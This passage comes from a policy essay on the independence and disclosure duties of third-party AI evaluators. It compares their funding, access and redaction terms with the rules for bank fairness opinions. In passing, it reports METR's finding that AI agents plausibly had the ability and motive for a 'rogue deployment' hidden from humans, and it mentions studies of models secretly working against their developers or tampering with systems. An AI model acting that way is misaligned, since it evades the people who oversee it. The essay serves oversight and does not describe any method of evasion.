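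Accenture pays to use Claude, earns fees from clients who want help with it, and will now earn fees for evaluating it. If its evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, its consultants might have to explain to clients why they had recommended it. Rule 5150 would require a bank with comparable ties to one side of a merger to disclose a material relationship, though not the amounts involved.

Accenture has other AI partners, which weakens the conflict somewhat. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. Clients who lost confidence in Claude could switch to OpenAI's models and still hire Accenture. A finding that made businesses nervous about AI in general would be worse for the firm than one that only affected confidence in Claude.

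The relationship also benefits the evaluation. Anthropic says Accenture understands how companies use AI in practice and will bring that knowledge to its tests. An evaluator with no commercial experience of Claude would have to get that knowledge from someone else.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out requirements for independence, including holding no equity in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could probably survive losing all its business with Anthropic, so it may well be financially independent. But a consultant who leads its Claude practice might depend heavily on Anthropic even if the firm doesn't, and a test of the whole firm can miss this. Faculty's evaluators work for the same firm as that consultant, just as the members of a bank's fairness committee work for the same bank as the deal team.

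### Access and the Frontier Risk Report

An evaluator that takes no money may still have to bargain over what it sees and what it publishes. For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it private information, such as how they used those models themselves (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge.

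METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve the non-public evidence for the public version, according to METR's posts in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR acknowledged in the report that its relations with the companies had shaped the process. The companies had a "silent exit" option, and METR left out some claims unflattering to them.

A company that can leave quietly has some power over a report even if it stays. Suppose METR wants to include an embarrassing finding about one of four participants. If the company withdraws, METR loses the finding and everything else it learned there, and the public may never know why the company left. METR might reasonably decide to drop the finding and keep the company. A merger adviser who persuades a board to abandon a bad deal also leaves no public trace, but the shareholders are spared the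 deal, whereas an AI developer that withdraws would still have its models and their risks.

The companies might have refused any other terms, since nothing required them to let METR in. The process seems to have left METR free to reach the worrying conclusion it published about the four companies as a group, but to have made it harder for readers to learn which company gave the most cause for worry.

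### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's work at Anthropic later in 2026 is a fuller example of unpaid work on a developer's terms. Anthropic invited METR to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of the change came from using AI to do the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5.

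METR's work lasted about eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR received no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

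Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, but METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It got more access than it had expected, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote it as calling its access to internal data "unprecedented".

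Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these fitted about equally well. The benchmarks alone could therefore support a claim that the pace had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled. METR's judgement of "about twice" also rested on other evidence, some of it not public.

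Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that competitors could use the details to speed up their own work. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and said that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

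Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, because a safety assessment that helped every developer speed up might do more harm than good. But the same defence would also cover much material that is merely awkward, and outsiders can't judge whether the redactions were justified without seeing what Anthropic removed. Chan and Huamani report that when the assessment appeared, the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, so it had unusually strong reasons to protect both its secrets and its reputation.

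A company that relies on a fairness opinion has less freedom over what it discloses, because Item 1015 lets its shareholders inspect the full report. Readers of METR's assessment, by contrast, got the conclusion and a description of the gaps.

METR nevertheless used its access to criticize Anthropic. In August the company had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators, as Brinsa recounts. Chan and Huamani quote METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), added that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

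No one could have made the criticism about the factor of 1.97 without Anthropic's cooperation. An evaluator that gave up its access to be independent would have had only the public report. Dependence on access is therefore harder to remove than a success fee. A board can pay its bank a flat fee and get much the same analysis, but nobody can assess a developer's internal data without getting it from the developer or having the legal power to demand it.

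### What evaluators can publish

Anthropic cannot veto reports by METR's embedded team, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. In October, Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded evaluators. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks all four are good choices but argues that the agreements fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators instead get the access OpenAI thinks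 each assessment needs.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports on whether its models might secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

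These terms look better for readers than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published a year earlier. One excerpt required an evaluator to submit its work for OpenAI's "review and approval in writing" before publishing anything.

| Agreement | What the developer controls | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Approves each publication in advance | The excerpts mention no right to report what OpenAI removed |
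| METR's assessment at Anthropic, 2026 | May redact any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, 2026 | May request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refusals to confirm information affect the conclusions |

An evaluator's right to report redactions partly makes up for the developer's power to make them. Suppose an evaluator finds ten pieces of evidence, six of them bad for the developer, and the developer removes five of those six. Readers then see four reassuring facts and one worrying one. If they know that the evaluator relied heavily on the missing evidence, they will give less weight to the balance of what remains and more to the evaluator's own conclusion. They then need to know whether to trust the evaluator, so its other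 ties matter more when redaction is heavier.

Apollo's ban on removals "simply because a finding is unfavorable" is useful but hard to enforce. Much of what an evaluator learns inside a developer is confidential, including most of the unfavourable findings, so OpenAI could often cite confidentiality when it wants something removed. Apollo can at least explain the effect of a removal.

METR's agreement with OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that METR will set its own priorities within the run and the agreed access. METR can therefore choose what to look for, but only within limits OpenAI has set. Disclosing the scope would help a reader here more than disclosing the fee, because a clean result from one run is weak evidence about the others.

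Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make their models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. There is nothing wrong with such work, and it may do more for safety than a public report would. But OpenAI announced Goodfire's work alongside three assessments that look more independent, so readers could easily assume that Goodfire is checking OpenAI on their behalf.

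### Investors and possible buyers

Goodfire also has a financial tie to OpenAI's closest competitor, Anthropic, which has invested in it. No fee disclosure would reveal this tie. An investor that competes with the developer could benefit from harsh findings or from knowledge of how the developer's models work, whereas the usual worry is that an evaluator will be too kind to the developer. But an evaluator has little reason to favour an investor that owns a small fraction of it and has no say in running it.

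OpenAI had an interest in the company too. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be worth more on its own. A possible sale on that scale would matter far more to Goodfire than any likely evaluation fee. With a hypothetical fee of $5 million, the purchase price would be more than a thousand times as large. In *Atheros*, the court thought shareholders should know about a contingent fee that was only about 50 times the rest of the bank's pay.

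Goodfire's refusal this year suggests that its owners were not simply waiting for an offer. But they could still sell later, and a company that might sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A disclosure rule that covered only completed transactions would miss this incentive. Rule 5150 has a similar gap for business that a bank only hopes to win.

### Shared funders and former colleagues

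Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that METR could not fill that role. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic can end their access if they cause trouble.

Gyges also points to personal ties that METR had disclosed in an earlier assessment. METR wrote that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. An accountant with close personal ties to people at a company would normally have to step aside from auditing it, and Gyges thinks METR would often fail the same test.

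Gyges links METR's funding to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder of work on AI that gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Under an earlier name, Coefficient Giving funded the research centre from which METR split off. METR has since mostly cut that tie, Gyges writes, but it received $10 million from a program of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

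That last step is the weakest part of the case. Even if the suspicion is correct, METR would have to believe that criticizing Anthropic would upset the investors, that the investors would complain to their charity, and that the charity would influence RAND's next grant, and each of these steps weakens the pressure. The facts about the funders' investments are more useful than the theory because readers can weigh them without assuming anyone had a plan. As METR states it, its ban on donations from frontier developers' employees does not cover a developer's outside investors, whose shares may give them a larger interest in its success than many employees have.

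Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a broader version of this argument about the AI Evaluator Forum. This group of twelve research organisations has called for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators and published a standard for evaluators, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and a program director at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, one of the forum's members. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce.

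Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors had paid for the organisations that inspect oil companies. The comparison shows why such ties could damage public trust, which is the essay's main point, but it doesn't show whether they have changed any finding. People who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have often learned about them at a developer or with a grant from one of a few charities, so excluding everyone with such a history would leave very few experts.

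An evaluator's past job at a developer may matter less than the prospect of a future one. Someone who has left OpenAI and sold any shares has little to gain from pleasing it, and may even be more willing to criticize it. An evaluator who hopes the developer will hire them has a reason to please it now. The judge in *Atheros* made the company disclose when its chief executive had learned that the buyer intended to employ him, and the date of any job discussion between an evaluator and a developer would be just as relevant to an evaluation.

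METR says that its independent funding has been crucial, and that it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain. In a policy that Bak-Coleman quotes, METR asks staff to imagine publishing every detail of a potential conflict and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". This resembles Delaware's materiality test, except that METR applies the test to itself, while in Delaware a judge can overrule the company's answer, as happened in the TerraForm case.

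METR's record is a better defense against its critics than its policy is. METR lists ten evaluations and reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's work between October 2025 and early November 2026, seven of them about Anthropic. In one, published on May 8, 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on research risks did not adequately support its conclusion. Three months later Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and in October it invited six METR staff to work in its offices. In the formula above, that criticism doesn't seem to have lowered q by much.

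One developer's response to one well-known evaluator doesn't show how developers would treat others. Anthropic had publicly named METR as a suitable evaluator in September, so ending its access would have been embarrassing. A small evaluator without $71 million in commitments, or one the press doesn't know, could lose its access after a critical report and few people would notice. Such an evaluator would have the strongest reasons to soften its findings, and readers would be least likely to find out if it did.

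## What AI evaluators disclose now

AI evaluators mostly decide for themselves what to tell readers about their ties to developers. Since December 2025 they have had a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which includes questions about conflicts of interest. Laws and official codes in California, New York and the European Union now also cover outside evaluation, but they address what developers must report much more than what evaluators must disclose about themselves.

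### FrontierMath and the gap in reporting

A dispute over a mathematics test showed why evaluators might want a common standard. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, and many readers learned only then that OpenAI had funded the test.

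Some contributors had not known either. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set Epoch was holding back, and had promised verbally not to train its models on them.

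OpenAI's access to the problems mattered more than its payment. A developer that can see the problems might do better than its competitors even if it keeps its promise, because its staff know what kind of mathematics to work on. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. That version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December and used less computing power, so the difference in scores is not good evidence that OpenAI misused the problems. But a reader who knew only that OpenAI had paid would not have thought to ask whether it had misused them.

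The disclosure came too late to be useful to the contributors, who had already handed over their problems. Shareholders, similarly, usually hear about a bank's conflict after the negotiations are over. Epoch could not have told the contributors sooner without breaking its contract with its funder, so a disclosure rule that applied only to evaluators would have forced it to break either the rule or the contract.

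FrontierMath could be used to test any developer's models, but assessments of a single company's model had a similar problem. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang, Reuel and Casper examined published evaluation reports and found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had to the model. Staufer and colleagues proposed attaching a card to each report that gives this information, along with the evaluation's scope and methods, how its integrity is protected and how it is reviewed.

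A report that doesn't mention conflicts is hard to interpret because the evaluator may have none, may have some but prefer not to discuss them, or may never have considered the question. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of twelve evaluation projects, encountered this problem and warned readers that "not documented" meant unreported, not absent.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published the first version of AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025. It covers an evaluator's independence, its access to the system and the transparency of its work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes AEF-1's main provisions on conflicts of interest.

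Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the company providing the AI system has not exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". An evaluator that the developer controls therefore fails the standard even if it discloses that control, while one with lesser ties can meet it by disclosing them. AEF-1's rule on control resembles the Australian regulator's approach to independent experts, and the rest of the standard is closer to Rule 5150.

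Much depends on what counts as control. Suppose a developer provides 60% of an evaluator's income but never comments on its work. Both know the developer could ruin the evaluator by ending the contract. But the wording concerns control that the developer "did not exercise", so the evaluator could argue that an unused power to end the contract doesn't count. It would then have to disclose the income as a potential conflict, and readers could decide how far to trust the evaluator.

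AEF-1 also breaks the duty to disclose into specific questions, which the evaluator answers in a checklist. One question is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Another covers equity stakes that a competitor holds in the evaluator. Much of the standard's practical value is in this checklist, because a written "no" is more informative than silence and gives critics a definite statement to check.

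Readers may take a "no" to mean more than it does. An evaluator can truthfully say that none of its staff work for the developer, even if one of them left the developer a month ago. A checklist with narrow questions can give readers the kind of partial account that the Delaware Supreme Court objected to in the Rural/Metro case, even if every answer is correct.

### Who has adopted it

Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND, founded the Forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists them and notes that the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under EU law, has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. The Forum names METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters.

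Those three also helped write the standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among the authors. METR also says in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that its staff contributed. It is natural for organizations that helped write a standard to use it first, so their adoption doesn't show that other evaluators or developers will accept its terms.

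Outsiders can check only some of the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* applied AEF-1 to its twelve projects without the contracts, because the parties had not published them. Three coders had to judge independence and access from public documents, and they agreed on each rating. An evaluator completing its own checklist knows far more than the coders did, but it also has an interest in the result.

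METR has used AEF-1 in long reports such as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which it says it had more editorial independence than in earlier work with developers. Shorter evaluations can disclose their terms in a few lines, as METR (2026) did in the "note on independence" that opens its summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version.

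The note gave readers important information they could not have guessed from the findings. METR had relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member, and had run only a few tests itself over ten business days. Anthropic could therefore suggest how to describe evidence that it had mostly supplied. But the note did not say what Anthropic changed. Australia's regulator would expect an expert to disclose such changes if they affected the analysis or conclusions.

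### Evaluators' own policies

Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff first write down each potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the work. They then consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment less. The policy relies more on this test than on a list of questions.

This test covers ties that a checklist might leave out, such as a close friendship or a job interview. Writing the details down probably helps too, since a conflict that seemed harmless may look worse once it is written out. The weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine the reader. Many people outside METR share its funders, friends and views about AI risk, and they might see nothing unusual in a tie that would worry a sceptic.

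METR's promise to disclose conflicts covers only those it has not mitigated. If it decides that it has dealt with one, for example by moving someone to another part of the project, readers may never learn of it. This keeps trivial details out of reports, but readers must rely on METR's judgement of whether the remedy was good enough. Under Rule 5150, a bank must disclose a material relationship even if its fairness committee has addressed it.

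Apollo Research publishes its own rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It rejects any pay that depends on the outcome of its work, turns down separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and takes anyone with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation.

Apollo and METR disagree about ordinary fees. Apollo generally asks for a fair market price because it thinks evaluators should be paid properly, while METR takes no money from AI companies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), headed by Miles Brundage, has a similar policy to METR's. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using several companies' models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that when a user on the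 social network X asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for one of AVERI's audits, Brundage said no and cited this policy.

When an evaluator publishes its policy, outsiders can at least catch violations. But they can't learn from a general policy what happened in a particular case, and readers shouldn't have to ask on social media. Because the policies differ, readers also can't assume that "independent" means the same thing in each report.

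### The Forum's open letter

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* set out stricter terms for evaluators who work inside a developer. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and senior staff of several evaluators.

The letter says frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators embedded with them. It also says the evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies and accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. They should keep full editorial control of their work and disclose and reduce any remaining conflicts of interest.

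The condition that payment not depend on findings would change little, since OpenAI and Apollo already say that they don't tie payment to findings. It might also miss the closest equivalent of a bank's success fee, which is a bonus paid to the evaluator if the developer releases the model. Such a bonus would not strictly depend on the findings, but it would give the evaluator a reason to avoid findings that might delay the release. No developer is known to pay this way, and the drafters could rule out such bonuses by also excluding payments that depend on the developer's release decision.

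The words "or other reward" may matter more. A developer that invites an evaluator back only after favourable reports is arguably rewarding it for those findings. But nobody would put that arrangement in a contract, so the condition would be very hard to enforce.

The letter's condition on other business is stricter and easier to check. Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an embedded evaluator seems inconsistent with it, because the two companies do so much other business together. Disclosing that business would not resolve the inconsistency, since the letter treats it as disqualifying.

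The letter also calls for evaluators to describe their methods, their access and the broader terms of the work. Companies could request temporary redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic had broader power over METR's autumn assessment. Limiting the reasons for redaction might make little difference in practice, because a company could probably defend most redactions like Anthropic's as protecting intellectual property. The time limit would help more, since readers would eventually see the evidence.

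The letter asks that evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and keep their funding. It also asks companies to embed several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. One evaluator's report might then reveal that another had softened its findings to stay on good terms with the company.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

The Forum's letter presents the AEF-1 standard as an example of the terms companies should standardize and enforce. In November 2026, Bak-Coleman criticized the Forum's members for their ties to the AI industry, and some people involved pointed to AEF-1 in response. In a second essay, published on December 3, Bak-Coleman argues that the standard is full of loopholes.

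One general complaint is that AEF-1 ignores what other fields have learned about conflicts of interest. Nearly all of its 39 references concern AI, and around a third are to its authors' own work, by Bak-Coleman's count. Medicine was an obvious place to look. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has a conflict-of-interest policy about a page long. A large Cochrane review, which Bak-Coleman linked to in the first essay, found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies did.

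Bak-Coleman illustrates the specific objections with an invented example. A brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives the sister his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave up. He also fears that he will get no more invitations if his report is critical. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

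That may be true of the checklist, but section 2.4 also imposes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and the brother could hardly deny having one. The example shows that someone could use the specific questions as an excuse for not disclosing a conflict, but doing so would still violate the standard. Specific questions still matter because people reluctant to mention a conflict will find it easier to overlook a general duty than to give a false answer.

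#### Recent jobs and job offers

The question about employment covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It would cover an evaluator who also works for the developer, but not one who left the developer last year, finished a consulting contract there in the spring, or is discussing a job there.

Bak-Coleman gives the examples of Tom Cunningham and Luke Hewitt. Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, and METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credits him with work on evaluations and infrastructure. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his previous job. Hewitt had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion before co-writing a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Both men describe their work for OpenAI on their own websites, so neither was hiding it, and Bak-Coleman does not show that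 it affected any finding. But readers shouldn't have to look up each contributor to learn about such ties.

The criticism is fair, and a time limit would answer it. The journal PNAS treats interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission, while Rule 5150 uses two years for a bank's relationships. The longer period would cover more people who once worked at a developer, which could be most of the experts in a small field. But AEF-1 only requires disclosure of such ties, so a longer period would not prevent anyone from taking part.

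Job offers are a more serious omission. Bak-Coleman reports that an evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, while the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. That answer was accurate but omitted the tie most likely to worry a reader.

Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's report. METR apparently disclosed them even though no question on the checklist required it. This counts in favour of METR's broader policy, which also requires staff to record how a person with a conflict contributed. Readers need that detail because they would worry less about a job applicant who checked a spreadsheet than about one who wrote the conclusions.

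#### Competitors' stakes

Section 2.2 prohibits the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't mention control by the developer's competitors. OpenAI could in theory control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic's models. AEF-1 would require the evaluator to disclose any equity OpenAI held in it, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges, but would not disqualify the evaluator because of that equity.

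Read literally, the standard has this gap, and it is hard to see why anyone would want it. A competitor's subsidiary is no more independent than the developer's own, although its bias would be towards harsh findings. Disclosure seems adequate for small ownership stakes, however. Bak-Coleman's example is Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI, and the public announcements do not suggest that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

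Medical guidelines offer a compromise. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count an expert's relationship with a company as relevant if the company's product competes with one under discussion. The expert can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations the relationship affects. An AI evaluator could likewise let a staff member with a stake in a competitor of the developer being evaluated explain how a test works, but not decide what the results mean.

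#### Family and friends

For family interests, AEF-1 seems to focus on direct equity held by a spouse, partner or dependant. It would therefore not cover the sister's shares in Bak-Coleman's example, or a close friendship with the person who runs the team under evaluation.

Deciding which relationships to cover is harder. A company can ask its staff about a spouse's shares and expect a definite answer, but staff may not know what a sibling owns, and almost everyone in a small field has friends at a developer. Gyges observes that an accountant would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. A company could therefore reasonably ask staff whether a sibling or a current or former partner works at the developer. For ordinary friendships, a general statement like METR's admission that some staff have strong social ties to AI companies may be the most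 readers can expect.

#### Future access

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with a developer's power to withhold future access. This is correct, but almost any disclosure rule would have the same limit. A statement that the evaluator hopes to be invited back would appear in nearly every report, like the stock sentence about a bank's contingent fee, so it would not help readers tell evaluators apart.

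An evaluator could disclose more specific facts, such as when its agreement ends, whether the developer can end it early and whether the two have discussed further work. An evaluator with two years of guaranteed access has less to fear than one whose access expires the week after its report. The open letter's protections against retaliation would address the problem more directly by reducing the threat.

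#### Donors' holdings

The last objection is that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The quoted text supports this as well, because Section 2.2 is about control by the developer and doesn't cover a donor who owns some of the developer's shares. Asking who owns equity in the evaluator won't reveal these stakes at the many evaluators that are nonprofits and have no shareholders.

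A rule would have to specify how much an evaluator must find out about its donors' financial interests. An evaluator can ask a wealthy donor about large holdings in the companies it evaluates. But METR, for example, receives some of its money through pooled funds, which combine gifts from many people, and it may have no way to learn what each of them owns. Disclosing each large donor's known interests in a developer would be practical and would address most of Bak-Coleman's concerns.

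In the first essay, Bak-Coleman anticipated the reply that some of these donors had moved their shares into charities and that former employees had sold theirs. Bak-Coleman answered that the concern was the structure as a whole and how it looks to the public, not anyone's intentions. That answer is reasonable for a question about legitimacy, but a disclosure rule should distinguish people who have given up their shares from people who still hold them, because the first group no longer gains when the price rises. The Forum does not seem to have published a reply to the second essay, which had been out for only two days by December 5.

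### What laws and pledges require

AEF-1 and the open letter are voluntary for evaluators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys firmer arrangements that US lawmakers, officials and companies have proposed. Neither a duty to have an outside evaluation nor a duty to report one requires anyone to disclose the evaluator's interests.

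| | Duty to use outside evaluators | Duty to report their involvement | Duty to disclose their interests to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, to the public | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes, to the public | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, to the AI Office | No |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and whose models are trained with the most computing power. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarize its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

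A developer could comply with SB 53 by stating that an outside organisation had tested its model for biological risks, without mentioning that it had paid for the test or owned part of the tester. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, so a developer might break it by praising the independence of an evaluator it secretly controlled. Just naming the evaluator probably would not break that rule.

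New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its rules on outside evaluation largely follow SB 53's, so both states will require developers to report on evaluators but not to disclose the evaluators' interests.

The EU goes further with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary but which developers can follow to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early and could not find any. They must also send the AI Office any available evaluator reports, or explain why they used no external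 evaluators.

The Code addresses evaluators' conflicts of interest by limiting whom the developer may choose. An independent evaluator should not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and the developer must not control the evaluator's conclusions. This is stricter than a disclosure rule, at least on paper. But the developer chooses the evaluator and justifies the choice to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The Code also leaves open how large a fee makes an evaluator financially dependent. The AI Office has held a workshop on such questions and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

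American federal policy relies more on executive action and promises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen Executive Order 14409, arguing that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence they can verify. An executive order directs federal agencies, so the government would normally need a statute, or a condition in its contracts, to make private evaluators disclose their interests.

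Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. In describing the pledge, Anthropic mentioned no duty to disclose what the evaluators earn or own. It named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators in the same announcement, and the three have very different ties to the company.

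## Where the comparison fails: an evaluation has no single outcome

A company can promise its bank a success fee because a merger closes on a specific day, when the buyer pays and takes ownership, and the contract can tie the fee to that event. An AI evaluation has no such event, so a rule about success fees may miss an evaluator's largest financial interest.

A developer could try to treat a model's release as the outcome instead, but release often happens in stages. The developer's staff may use the model first, then some customers, then everyone, under changing restrictions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models the company had not released and describes a review that takes place before staff use a new one. Brinsa points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. A bonus due on public release would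 pay nothing for a model that stayed inside the company, however much risk it created there.

The judgements also keep changing. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of its models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions as "very low". SiliconANGLE reports that a later edition raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving the models. Anthropic also disclosed in August, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. An evaluator that had vouched for those filters would have had to reconsider its judgement. A bank seldom has to revisit its opinion after a sale, because the shareholders have already been paid.

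### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

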